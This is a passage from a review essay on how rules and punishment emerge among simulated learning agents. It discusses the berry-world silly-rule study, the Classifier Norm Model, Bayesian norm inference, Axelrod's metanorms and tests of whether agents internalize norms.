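The berry study also lacks some useful comparisons. Köster and colleagues did not train populations with only the silly rule, which would have shown whether agents learn to punish equally well when no rule is useful. They also did not add a second poisonous berry with its own taboo. If the silly rule helps by supplying more violators, a second important rule should provide just as much practice at punishing. No independent replication appears to have been published since 2022, so the result still depends on one team's simulations.

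Even very reliable punishment does not always teach compliance. In NormGym, where penalties are automatic, Li and colleagues trained two versions of DQN, a standard learner that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. They tested both on a familiar layout. Without penalties, both versions reached the goal in at least 98 percent of tests, but they reached it while obeying the hidden rule in only 6.7 and 8.7 percent. With penalties, the share of tests in which they reached the goal and obeyed the rule rose only to 8.0 and 12.7 percent, and the share in which they reached the goal at all fell to 10.7 and 16.0 percent.

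The researchers switched the penalties for collisions and violations on and off together, so the rule alone may not explain the drop. The hidden rules also cover matters such as procedure and resource allocation, which are harder to learn than avoiding one colour of berry. Even if a silly rule improved enforcement in such a world, it might do little for compliance.

The earnings gain in the berry world was also temporary. In the 2020 study, populations with the silly rule continued to avoid poison better, but they earned more only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues suggest that this may be because enforcing the silly rule lowers earnings without any direct benefit, and because agents may avoid poison partly by moving more slowly, which also means eating less.

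The payoffs are consistent with the first reason. At one berry every five steps, an agent poisoned at step 200 of a 1,000-step episode loses about 480 points by the end. Preventing that loss would offset 24 punishments over the harmless berry, at 20 points each. While many agents still eat pink berries, a small increase in compliance can therefore make up for many pointless punishments. Once populations with only the important rule have also learned to avoid the poison, the silly rule can prevent much less harm, but agents still lose points whenever someone breaks it. In the 2021 version, Köster and colleagues call these losses a "strong counterweight" to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

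### From berries to human customs

Köster and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why human societies have so many arbitrary rules. They also discuss older explanations, such as that silly rules might be low-effort signals of group membership, or that people might copy every custom they inherit because they cannot tell which ones keep them alive. The researchers find these explanations incomplete because a society could save effort by keeping fewer such rules.

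In the 2021 version, Köster and colleagues argue that a group wanting more practice can make up silly rules whenever it needs them, whereas adding another useful rule requires some insight into cause and effect. But nobody in a real group has to add silly rules for the sake of practice, and the harder question is whether the benefit could cause such rules to spread.

Köster and colleagues accept that higher average payoffs do not explain why silly rules evolved. Individuals who ignore a silly rule, or leave others to enforce it, may do better than their neighbours even if the group gains from having it. An evolutionary explanation would have to show that the benefit to groups outweighs this advantage to individuals. The researchers argue that selection would act on a general inclination to punish whatever the group forbids, and not on each rule separately. Silly rules could then survive alongside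 useful ones. The simulation does not test this, because it contains no competition between groups and the researchers supplied the reward for punishing.

All twelve agents in a population start as beginners, so at first nobody can punish well, whereas children grow up among adults who already enforce the rules. Children also seem to learn to comply before they learn to enforce, the opposite order from the agents, since early enforcement builds on early compliance according to *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023). A shortage of skilled punishers may therefore be much less of an obstacle for children. One could test this in the berry world by occasionally replacing a few trained agents with beginners and seeing whether a silly rule still helps.

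People can also follow arbitrary rules without punishment. In the baseline experiments of *Why people follow rules*, 55 to 70 percent of participants obeyed a costly and pointless rule while alone and anonymous. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's norm-inferring agents also learned without sanctions, although the researchers left open what would motivate such agents to comply. In both cases, more practice at punishing would add little.

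Researchers who worked on the berry study have since differed on how much explanation silly rules need. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Gillian Hadfield, uses arbitrary norms to test language models and still describes silly rules as essential to the stability of a normative system. It also cites earlier theory suggesting that group enforcement can stabilize almost any arbitrary rule. If that is right, a silly rule could persist without benefiting anyone.

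Leibo and colleagues, including Köster, take this second route in their 2026 theory of appropriateness. The theory defines norms by conventional sanctioning, and conventions can be arbitrary, so the way norms arise does little to limit what they forbid. On this view, a group could come to punish eating a harmless berry simply because its members had got into the habit of doing so.

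## Can agents form their own rules from one another's sanctions?

A rule can emerge from habit only if agents learn what their neighbours tend to punish and then punish the same things. Vinitsky and colleagues built an agent that does this, the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), which they described in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. In the CNM simulations, nothing counts as a violation until the agents have made a practice of punishing it, whereas in the berry world the researchers wrote the rule and the environment marked every violator.

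### What every agent can see

Agents punish a neighbour by zapping it with a short-range beam. Every agent is told about every zap, including those far outside its view. At each step, the environment sends all agents a list with one entry for each case where one agent had another in range. The entry records who could zap whom, what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the list to gossip, or to a database where cars could log every honk.

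The agents keep their rewards and policies private. The motivating example is companies whose self-driving cars use the same roads. These companies may not want to publish what they reward their cars for, and human drivers couldn't spell out their own rewards if they tried, but any driver can sanction another by honking.

The potential punisher's view is a single picture, which is enough because agents in these games change colour according to what they have recently done. The researchers compare this to scolding a child with chocolate all over its face without having seen it steal the cookie.

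### Predicting what the group punishes

Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that takes a picture c and outputs Ψ(c), the estimated probability that an agent in that situation would zap. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a set of predictions fits the facts:

L = −(1/M) Σ [ z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

The sum runs over the M entries in the list, and z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not. An entry with Ψ(c) = 0.7 adds 0.36 to the sum if the agent fired and 1.20 if it did not.

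Agents usually don't zap, so a network trained on the raw list could do well by always predicting that nobody will. The researchers therefore draw 32 zaps and 1,024 cases of not zapping from each batch of data and average the two groups separately, which gives them equal weight.

This weighting strongly affects what the agents learn. Suppose that agents firing almost at random zap grey neighbours at 3 percent of opportunities and red neighbours at 2 percent, and that they meet both equally often. On the raw list, the best predictions would be 0.03 and 0.02, and neither colour would look punishable. With equal weights, they become about 0.55 for grey and 0.44 for red. An output above 0.5 now means only that agents zap this kind of neighbour more often than average, so a chance difference of one percentage point is enough to put grey above 0.5 and red below it.

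### The reward for punishing with the group

When an agent zaps another, it receives a bonus or a penalty on top of its reward from the game:

Ω = +α if Ψ(c) ≥ 0.5, and Ω = −β if Ψ(c) < 0.5

An agent that does not zap gets neither. The policy also receives the classifier's yes-or-no prediction as an input, so the agent does not have to guess which zaps will earn the bonus.

In one example, agents eat apples worth 1 point each and have to clean up pollution to make the apples grow. Agent A has agent B in range, and B is grey because it has eaten many apples without cleaning. A's classifier outputs 0.7, so A gains 1.0 point (α) by zapping B, as much as it would by eating an apple. The zap freezes B for 25 steps and leaves a mark. If anyone zaps B again before the mark fades, B loses 10 points and is out of the game for another 25 steps. If the classifier had output 0.3, A would have lost 2.0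 points (β) for the zap, and the effect on B would have been the same.

The zap also goes on the public list with z = 1. Every agent's classifier then moves slightly towards predicting zaps against grey agents, so zapping the next grey agent is a little more likely to earn a bonus.

The bonus depends on A's own classifier, so A can be wrong about the group and still receive it. The researchers gave agents a motive to punish but no added motive to obey. Agents learn to clean because they lose time and points when they are zapped, much as in the berry world.

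### Two games with more than one good rule

In both games, the agents must work, and must work towards the same goal. Early in training, an agent has little reason to work because too few others are working. The researchers call this the start-up problem. Once most agents work, each would do better by eating while the others keep working, which is the free-rider problem.

In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries, and can replant any patch in another colour. Each colour grows at a rate proportional to its share of the field, so planting the whole field in one colour triples the harvest compared with an equal split of the three. But the agents favour different colours. Half of them get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other.

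The following figures assume that the agents eat everything that grows and take berries regardless of colour:

| Field | Harvest | Average points per berry | Total, relative to the harvest of an even mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Even mix | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A blue field is therefore the worst crop to agree on, but still more than twice as good as no agreement.

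The other game is a version of Clean Up with a start-up problem. There are two kinds of pollution, and apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other. If half of the agents clean one kind and half clean the other, their work achieves nothing, so they all have to settle on the same kind to clean.

Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned. Those that eat without working turn grey, either immediately or after a delay, depending on the game. Zapping also has a purely selfish use, since a frozen neighbour cannot take the nearest berry.

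### What the agents converged on

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the planting game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared CNM agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without the bonus. In the planting game, the most common colour came to fill more than half the field on average. In the cleaning game, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution. Total reward rose in both games. The totals include the points agents lost when zapped and exclude the bonuses for punishing, so the agents did not simply earn more by zapping.

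With the bonus, the number of zaps stayed about the same in the planting game and went up in the cleaning game. Groups without the bonus also zap a great deal, partly to compete for food, so the gain must have come from a change in who got hit. The researchers estimated the chance of being zapped for each colour of agent in the planting game and found that, with the bonus, grey agents and those planting the second most common crop ran a higher risk relative to those planting the dominant one. An agent could then learn from its own losses which crop to plant.

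The agents learned to avoid punishment, which isn't quite the same as learning to do useful work. In an earlier version of the planting game, agents in a field of one colour had little left to replant and turned grey after eating, which made them look like free-riders. To avoid this, they rapidly recoloured berries. The researchers then changed the game so that eating turns an agent grey less often as the field becomes more uniform.

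Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that agents can form only rules that a single picture can reveal. The agents could hardly have formed a rule against eating berries that another agent had planted, because the picture does not show who planted what. The researchers also coloured agents according to their work, which made some rules much easier to form than others, though the agents still chose among those rules themselves.

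As in the berry study, the researchers chose the payoffs for punishing, but here they tried an alternative. In the cleaning game they set both α and β to 0.9, so that an agent could profit by zapping a hard-working neighbour if this won it an extra apple. Total reward fell slightly but stayed above that of agents without the bonus. The result does not seem to depend on making the penalty for a wrong zap twice the reward for a right one.

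### The bandwagon effect

Groups settle on a rule because small chance differences in who gets zapped tend to grow. If agents happen to zap grey agents slightly more often than red ones, the classifiers learn to predict zaps against grey. Agents then gain by zapping grey neighbours and lose by zapping red ones, so the difference in the next batch of data is larger and easier to learn. All the classifiers learn from the same public list, so they tend to move in the same direction. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

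Nothing in this process checks whether the rule is good. If many agents happen to plant blue early on and zap those who don't work, the classifiers learn to treat blue planters as acceptable. In some runs the field turned blue and stayed that way, although every agent would have been at least as well off with red or green. Half of the agents would have earned twice as much per berry with red, and the other half would have done so with green.

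An agent that tries to change the crop on its own does badly. It spends time planting instead of eating, its few red berries grow slowly because red has a small share of the field, and other agents zap it for its colour. The group could change crops only if many agents switched at about the same time, and they have no way to arrange that.

Early accidents matter even more because the agents did most of their learning in the first 100 million steps. After that, most runs changed little, although one returned to general free-riding. The researchers also stopped training the classifiers partway through, because otherwise the gains did not last. They do not claim to understand fully how a group selects one rule over another, and they accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or very unfair rules.

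### When agents see only the sanctions around them

Real groups rarely have a complete record of who punished whom. In one variant of the cleaning game, Vinitsky and colleagues trained each classifier only on the zaps that its own agent observed. These groups still earned more than groups without the bonus, but less than groups with public sanctions. The researchers suggest that each agent had too few examples and so learned a noisier version of the rule. Agents that see different zaps may also learn different rules, so some punish what others approve of.

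Being zapped was as bad in this variant as before. The agents lost only information about zaps elsewhere, so the drop in reward reflects how much that information had helped them. It might help more in the planting game, which has more agents and three crops to choose from, but the test covered only the cleaning game.

### Inferring rules without any punishment

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan removed sanctions altogether. Their agents live in a world of apple trees, a river that needs cleaning and marked territories. They start with a list of 68 possible rules, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory. An agent treats each rule as a hypothesis and updates its belief by Bayes' rule after seeing what others do:

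P(rule | actions) ∝ P(actions | rule) × P(rule)

Suppose an agent is initially 5 percent confident that the ban exists. It expects others to leave an apple in foreign territory 90 percent of the time if the ban exists, and 30 percent of the time if it does not. Each apple left alone triples the odds in favour of the ban. After six such observations the agent is more than 97 percent confident, and a single theft would lower that to about 85 percent. Agents in the simulation get these probabilities by planning. They work out what someone who wanted apples but respected the rule would do, and compare that with what they see, so they treat passing up a desirable apple as evidence of a rule.

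The agents obey because the researchers built in a cost of breaking a rule:

r′ = r − Σ P(rule) × C(rule) × v

Here r is the ordinary reward, C is the cost attached to the rule, and v is 1 if the agent's behaviour breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The more firmly an agent believes in a rule, the more reward it loses by breaking it, even if no other agent notices.

A Bayesian newcomer placed among three experienced agents learned most of their five rules within 300 steps. Agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error need many millions of steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Bayesian agents already have the list of candidate rules, can see everything that happens and know how to plan.

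By the end, the newcomer had found 83 percent of the real rules, but only 32 percent of the rules it accepted were real. In some runs, it concluded that moving was forbidden when more than 55 percent of the river was dirty. Regular cleaning kept the river below that level, so no agent had broken this imaginary rule.

The newcomer made the opposite mistake about a duty to pay the cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed. Its average confidence in the rule was 0.4 after 300 steps. If someone had punished a farmer for not paying, the newcomer would have had reason to believe the duty existed.

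Without sanctions, a rule also survives only if newcomers can see other agents following it. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with new ones that did not know the rules, a ban on picking too many apples passed from one generation to the next even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river did not pass on reliably even when agents lived for 600 steps. Only agents in a particular role had these duties, so newcomers had few chances to see anyone perform them.

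Finally, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested groups of three agents that began with little belief in any rule. Each agent tried out rules at random for ten steps at a time, favoring those it thought more likely to be in force. When one agent happened to follow a rule, the others took this as evidence for the rule and became more likely to follow it too. The groups converged on shared rules without any zaps, through something like a bandwagon effect. Many of these rules were silly. The researchers attribute this to the built-in penalty for violations, which leads agents to keep following any rule they believe in, whether or not it does any good.

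### Evidence of a rule and a motive to obey it

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction can both provide evidence that a rule exists and give agents a motive to obey it. Their own agents don't need sanctions for either purpose, because they get the evidence from watching one another and the motive from the built-in cost.

In the CNM, the target of a zap suffers a loss and may change its behaviour, while onlookers learn from the public list what the group punishes and use this to decide whom to zap. An onlooker that has never been zapped has no direct reason to stop free-riding, however well it can predict that free-riders get punished. Other agents' punishments would give it a motive only if it expected the same to happen to itself, and the design does not build in that expectation. Agents in the berry world have even less information, because the experimenters never tell them about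 punishments elsewhere. The public marks that Li and colleagues use in NormGym at least show an agent when others break the rule.

In their 2026 theory of appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues treat a sanction as essentially information. They define it as a social signal that makes a certain behaviour less likely in those who observe or remember the signal. People even learn by convention whether a signal expresses approval or disapproval. On this account, a frown can enforce a rule even if nobody loses anything by it, whereas in the CNM a zap that did no harm would not teach its target to comply.

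People seem to respond to both punishment and communicated norms. *Punish and Voice* (2013) combined laboratory experiments with computer simulations and found that communicating a norm raised cooperation, while material punishment helped maintain it. Where the norm was clear, punishment could be rarer and milder. If the same applied to learning agents, a group could use fewer zaps by announcing its rules, but neither the berry agents nor the CNM agents can do this.

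### Why almost any rule can last

Theorists reached the blue-berry result long before anyone trained a CNM agent. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, studied populations in which successful strategies spread. In one case, moralistic individuals perform some costly act and punish both those who don't perform it and those who fail to punish. If punishment is severe enough, this strategy is stable once it is common, whatever the act is.

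A simple calculation shows why the benefit to the group hardly matters. Suppose that an act costs the individual k points, that refusing brings a punishment of s points, and that the act changes the group's total by B points, shared equally among n members. Obeying is worthwhile if

s > k − B/n

In a group of 100, an act that harms the group by 50 points takes only half a point from each member. If k is 2, a punishment of 3 points is enough to enforce the act, whether it harms the group by 50 points or helps it by 50. The larger the group, the less an individual's decision depends on whether a rule is helpful or harmful.

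*Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (2022) presents an evolutionary model in which a norm spreads because it lowers the individual's payoff, and harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), human participants could pay into a common fund that left the whole group poorer. They paid in more when they could punish one another.

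Boyd and Richerson show that a rule can persist once nearly everyone enforces it. The CNM adds a way for such a rule to begin, since its agents start with no rule and arrive at one by accident. But these agents punish only because the researchers reward them for it, whereas individuals in Boyd and Richerson's stable case punish because they would be punished for not doing so. Henrich and Boyd (2001), summarizing the earlier work, explain that without such a threat, punishers can spread at first if punishing benefits them privately, but they remain a modest share of the population because others can enjoy the order punishers maintain without contributing to it.

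The agents' own preferences may still weaken a rule that none of them likes. Vinitsky and colleagues noticed slight drift late in training in fields that were mostly blue, and suggested this might be because no agent preferred blue.

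## Why would an agent punish, and does enforcement last?

Agents in the berry world and the CNM punish because the researchers reward them for it. Without that reward, a punisher usually loses more than it gains. Suppose a punisher gives up 20 points to deter violations that would have taken 60 points from a group of twelve. Every member saves 5 points, so the punisher ends up 15 points worse off and the others 5 points better off. Each member would therefore prefer to leave the punishing to someone else.

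Punishment creates a second-order free-rider problem, in which agents cooperate but leave the punishing to others. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) describes a case with contributors to a public good and punishers, who contribute just as much but also give up some of their payoff to penalize defectors. The contributors always get higher payoffs, because they receive the same benefits without bearing any of the burden of enforcement.

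Agents that learn by trial and error also find it hard to discover from rewards alone that punishing is worthwhile. A punisher loses points at once but gains only after another agent changes its behaviour, which may take many episodes. Agents that never punished gain just as much from that change.

The punisher's disadvantage shrinks as violations become rarer, because it has to punish less often. The disadvantage is therefore greatest at the start, before punishment has deterred anyone. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, gave agents trained with several standard learning methods a punishment action and found that this often failed to produce cooperation. In one of their games, two agents collect coins on a small grid. Taking any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2. With some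 of the methods, agents never learned to punish such taking effectively and kept taking every coin they could.

### Can reputation make punishing worthwhile?

People who punish wrongdoers may gain respect and attract better partners, which could make up for what they lose by punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested whether this works for learning agents. Five DQN agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with ten rounds in each of 2,000 episodes. Depending on the set-up, after each round the two players can punish each other (direct punishment), agents outside the pair can punish them (third-party punishment), or both. The researchers tested each of these three options with partners assigned at random and with partners chosen by reputation, and repeated each of the six set-ups twenty times.

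An agent's reputation is a number that everyone can see. It goes up by 1 when the agent cooperates and down by 1 when it defects. Punishing a defector adds 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracts 3. Agents cannot refuse a partner who chooses them, so a popular agent plays more games.

Punishing takes 3 points from the target and 10 from the punisher, but a punisher gets a refund if the target had defected. The researchers compared a refund of 7 points with one of 12:

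| Target | Punisher, refund of 7 | Punisher, refund of 12 | Target's loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defector | −3 | +2 | −3 |
| Cooperator | −10 | −10 | −3 |

None of the populations learned to punish with the smaller refund, and all ended in defection, while all six set-ups led to cooperation with the larger one. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner choice are not enough to solve the second-order free-rider problem for such agents.

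That conclusion holds for a loss of 3 points per punishment, but the researchers tested no values between −3 and +2, so reputation might still make up for a smaller loss. The design may also make the benefits of a good reputation hard to learn. Agents choose partners only at the start of an episode, so a punisher loses points immediately and plays any extra games later. Even when punishing was profitable, agents mostly learned to choose cooperators. They did not prefer punishers in general, although populations with direct punishment favoured agents that punished only defectors.

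With the larger refund, third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together led to the most. Yet populations with direct punishment and partner choice earned the most points. Where third parties could punish, agents continued to punish some cooperators. According to the table, each such mistake loses the group 13 points, compared with 1 point for punishing a defector. The results were similar when the researchers repeated the experiments with up to 30 agents.

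### Rewards and built-in drives

The larger refund works like the points for hitting marked agents in the berry world. Tang and colleagues call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that punishers profit directly. This seems too sweeping. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that some societies have let punishers take an offender's property. But a modeller who adds such a reward has assumed a solution to the problem, and still has to explain why a group would let punishers keep what they take.

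Vinitsky and colleagues instead treat the CNM's bonus as an inner drive to disapprove of whatever the group disapproves of. They assume that people have this drive, and their simulation doesn't explain how it arises. The drive can also dominate an agent's behaviour. When Tang and colleagues ran CNM agents in the coin game, both agents ended up punishing every action to collect the bonus, and neither learned to gather coins. But two agents are hardly a group, and if both punish all the time, each can correctly predict punishment and earn a bonus for it. The failure may therefore be weak evidence about the larger groups for which Vinitsky and colleagues designed the CNM.

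Tang and colleagues' own method doesn't reward agents for punishing, but it also removes their choice of whether to punish. Each agent uses a network to estimate which of another agent's actions would harm it most. A fixed formula then determines whether the agent punishes and how severely. The agent learns only what to do in the rest of the game, so it can't learn to leave punishing to others.

In a simple public goods game, each of five agents can put 1 point into a pool, which is tripled and split equally among all five. Contributing returns only 0.6 points to the contributor, a net loss of 0.4. If the other four each fine a non-contributor δ points, contributing is better when 4δ exceeds 0.4, or δ exceeds 0.1. The points an agent loses by punishing don't affect this threshold, because it has to punish whether or not it contributes. In simulations, that loss still mattered when fines were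 small. A fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every loss tested, up to 1.4 points, but a fine of 0.2 did so only when the punisher lost no more than 0.4 points.

### Punishing those who do not punish

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a metanorm, a rule that agents must also punish anyone who fails to punish a violation. The twenty agents in his simulation differ in boldness and vengefulness. An agent defects if its boldness is greater than the chance that any given agent will see the defection, which varies between occasions. Vengefulness is the probability that an agent punishes a defection it has seen. Defecting earns 3 points and takes 1 from everyone else, while punishing takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the target. Agents with high scores leave more copies of themselves, sometimes with mutated traits, but no individual agent learns.

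Cooperation tended to collapse without the metanorm but took hold in all five of Axelrod's 100-generation runs that included it. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) repeated the metanorm simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Cooperation was almost always in place after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run.

One reason is that agents can safely ignore a violation that hardly anyone sees. An agent that does so saves 2 points. If all eighteen possible onlookers are fully vengeful, each has a chance S of noticing the failure to punish and taking away 9 points, so the expected loss is

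18 × 9 × S = 162S

points. This is less than 2 when S is below about 1.2 percent. In Galan and Izquierdo's mathematical version of the model, agents under an established norm defect only when S is below 2.4 percent, so it pays to ignore about half of the defections that still occur.

Many generations may also pass without a defection. Vengeful and forgiving agents then score the same, and the average level of vengefulness drifts by chance. If vengefulness is low when an agent next defects, too few agents punish the defector, and bold agents spread.

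Galan and Izquierdo found that a stronger temptation to defect could keep the norm from collapsing. When defecting earned 10 points instead of 3, the norm survived in almost all runs. Agents took somewhat greater risks, so others saw more defections and more often caught agents who ignored them.

The metanorm also depends on very harsh penalties. In a single round, an agent can gain 3 points by defecting but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the points involved in punishing non-punishers by ten, the norm quickly collapsed. They consider the smaller figures more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom grumble at colleagues who didn't complain about the lateness.

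Axelrod also let one trait, vengefulness, govern both punishing defectors and punishing agents that fail to punish them. If agents could punish defectors while ignoring non-punishers, those that did so would have an advantage. Someone would have to punish those agents in turn, and would need a reason to do so, just as agents first needed a reason to punish defectors.

Groups can partly avoid this by collecting money for punishment in advance. Anyone who has not paid into the fund is then easy to identify even if no one breaks the rule, whereas a non-punisher looks just like a punisher until there is someone to punish. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) finds that such a fund can last in a simulated population, but only if the group also punishes non-payers severely enough.

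Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, object that Axelrod's agents need to know too much about one another. They copy successful strategies, which agents in a network of privately owned machines are unlikely to be able to see. The researchers therefore design a version in which agents learn by reinforcement instead, and can punish a non-punisher only if they saw the original violation. They also study how norms collapse in long runs of Axelrod's model, and suggest that such collapses might lead a group to set up a central authority.

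### When punishment reduces cooperation

If agents cannot cooperate without also having to punish, they may stop cooperating. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a 100-by-100 lattice, where each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, it gets 1.1 points and the cooperator loses 0.1. Each agent keeps a table of estimated values for cooperating and defecting, given each possible number of cooperators among itself and its neighbours. In every round, each cooperator has a 20 percent chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours. A punisher loses c points for each defector it punishes, and each of those defectors loses p points.

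Without punishment, about 47 percent of agents cooperated. When punishers gave up little to punish (low c), cooperation rose gradually as the strength of punishment, p, increased. When they gave up more (c = 0.4), weak punishment reduced cooperation to almost zero. Cooperation stayed there until p reached about 0.63, then jumped to a high level.

The payoffs help explain the fall. A cooperator already loses 0.1 points to each defecting neighbour. At c = 0.4, it also loses an average of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 points by punishing that neighbour, which nearly doubles the loss. The agent can avoid this added loss only by defecting itself, because the model doesn't let it cooperate without punishing, as a second-order free-rider would.

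For some values of c and p, the outcome also depends on history, an effect known as hysteresis. Zhao and colleagues kept p at 1, gradually raised c from 0 to 1 and then lowered it again. Over part of the range, the level of cooperation at a given c depended on whether c was rising or falling. In this range, agents learned to cooperate if at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood, counting themselves, had just cooperated, and to defect otherwise. A defector therefore switched only when two or more of its neighbours cooperated, so compact clusters of cooperators could grow while scattered cooperators died out. Two runs with identical settings ended in opposite ways, depending on whether such clusters formed in time.

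This hysteresis test varied the cost of punishing but did not remove punishment, so it doesn't show whether agents that had learned to cooperate under punishment would continue without it. To test that on this lattice, researchers would have to compare the result with the 47 percent of agents that cooperate without punishment.

### How enforcement can undo itself

Agents with a good reason to punish can still lose the ability to do it well once violations become rare. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations with third-party punishment, cooperation spread early. The researchers suggest that agents then met too few defectors to learn whom to punish, which may be why they kept punishing some cooperators. Under direct punishment, defection stayed common for about 350 episodes, which gave agents enough practice to learn to punish only defectors. But punishment then declined along with defection.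 In populations with partner choice, about a tenth of agents kept defecting, while in those without it, cooperation kept fluctuating as free-riding and punishment rose and fell in turn.

Agents that never meet a violator may not learn to punish. Tran and Yu (2026) found this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, where they trained small language models to set prices against copies of themselves.

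Punishing with the same accuracy also earns less reward when violations are rare. A punisher in the berry world breaks even if about 57 percent of its targets carry a mark. Suppose it punishes 90 percent of the marked agents it meets and mistakenly punishes 5 percent of the unmarked ones. If 30 percent of agents are marked, 89 percent of its targets will be violators. If only 5 percent are marked, this falls to 49 percent, and the punisher loses points on average. It then has to become more accurate or punish less, and it has few violators left to practise on.

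The CNM has a similar weakness in its classifiers, the networks that predict what the group punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues normally freeze them partway through training, after 50 million steps in the planting game. In ten runs of the cleaning game, they let the classifiers keep learning, and the group's total reward rose sharply, then quickly declined.

One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on new data loses something it learned earlier. Once agents have stopped free-riding, the classifiers no longer receive examples of free-riders getting zapped. They may then stop predicting punishment for free-riding, which would give agents less reason to punish it and could allow free-riding to return.

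The other explanation Vinitsky and colleagues offer is that random zaps mislead the classifiers. Agents still zap at random occasionally, and once nearly everyone is working, most of these zaps hit workers, so the classifiers may learn to classify work as behavior the group punishes.

The way the classifiers learn could make this more likely, because training gives zaps and non-zaps equal weight. Suppose that agents zap free-riders at 10 percent of opportunities and workers at 2 percent. The best prediction for a worker then depends on how many free-riders are left:

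| Free-riders among the agents in range | Predicted probability of zapping a worker |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 0.49 |

When almost no free-riders are left, a small random error can raise the prediction to 0.5, at which point zapping a worker earns the bonus. Agents still zap free-riders five times as often as workers.

Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish which explanation is right, and both may apply. One could test this late in training by running the classifiers on old images of free-riders and workers. If the classifiers had forgotten the rule, they should predict fewer zaps against free-riders than before, and if stray zaps had skewed their training, they should predict more against workers.

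Freezing the classifiers prevents both problems, but it stops the group from learning a better rule later. Tang and colleagues likewise freeze the network that identifies harmful actions before training the rest of the agent. Their formula reduces the probability of punishing an agent if earlier punishments have not made it defect less. It treats a very low rate of defection as a success, so agents do not stop punishing merely because violations have become rare.

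Agents might also keep punishing if violations continue, as they did in Galan and Izquierdo's runs when the temptation was stronger. A silly rule would add violations only until agents learned to obey it, but newcomers who did not know the rules could add them indefinitely. When everyone complies, researchers cannot tell from observation alone whether agents would still punish a violation. They could test this by adding an agent that breaks the rule on purpose.

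## What would count as internalizing a norm, and how could it be tested?

In a removal test, researchers train agents under sanctions, remove the sanctions, and measure whether the agents keep complying. Violations should return if the agents obeyed only to avoid punishment, and should stay rare if they have internalized the rule. However, researchers define internalization in different ways, and compliance can outlast punishment for reasons that fit none of their definitions.

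### Three accounts of internalization

The most modest account is from the sociologist John Finley Scott, whose *Internalization of norms* (1971) explained moral commitment as something people learn through reward and punishment. *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) summarizes his theory as the view that internalization makes compliance robust as long as the group never completely abandons its sanctions.

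That condition makes the theory hard to distinguish from deterrence. In the berry world, raising the risk of punishment by about 5 percentage points is enough to make a short detour worthwhile, so agents that still face some punishment may comply only because doing so increases their expected reward. A fairer test would lower the risk to 2 percent, then compare agents that used to face frequent punishment with agents that have never faced a risk above 2 percent.

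Andrighetto and colleagues object that people in ultimatum games follow fairness norms even when nobody observes them. In these games, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. This is weaker evidence against Scott than it seems, because someone who is unobserved for an hour has spent years among people who disapprove of unfairness and will go back to them afterwards. Sanctions are still part of that person's life.

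In their own account, an internalized norm becomes a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. They start from the idea that people hold many goals conditionally, as when someone wants to go to the beach tomorrow because they expect sun. Similarly, an agent that obeys to avoid a fine has a goal that depends on expecting the fine. Once the agent has internalized the norm, the goal depends only on believing that the norm exists and applies to it. Such an agent should keep complying if the police go on strike, but it may stop if the law is repealed.

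According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, the sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb norms from infancy, mostly from their parents, until they have a psychological need to conform. In his view, conforming is then satisfying in itself, the thought of deviating brings guilt or shame, and external sanctions play no role.

If Parsons is right, people who have internalized a norm should follow it whatever others do. Much of the evidence contradicts this as a general theory. In experiments by Cristina Bicchieri and colleagues, people usually complied only if they expected others to comply and believed others thought they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes an exception for norms that most people would never consider breaking, such as the one against killing a person who steps on your foot in a crowded bus.

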